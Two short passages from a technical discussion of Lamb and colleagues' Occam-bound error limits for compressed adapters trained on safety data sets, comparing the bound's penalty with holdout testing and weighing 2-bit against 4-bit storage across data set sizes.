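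Lamb and colleagues present their bounds as an alternative to holding out scarce safety data, but the benefit is doubtful even for the smallest data set, which has 792 examples. The simple Occam bound gives an 80-bit adapter a penalty of 19 points on that data set. Holding out a fifth of the examples for testing would reduce the penalty to about 10 points, and an adapter with so few adjustable numbers should lose little from training on only the other four-fifths.

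The best amount of compression depended on the amount of data. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 2 lengthens the 80-bit description to 144 bits. By the Occam bound, this adds about 6 percentage points to the penalty with 792 examples but only 0.3 with 300,567. On the two smaller data sets, 2 bits gave the lower average limit on error. On the two larger ones, 4 bits did, because the better fit lowered the limit by more than the longer description raised it.
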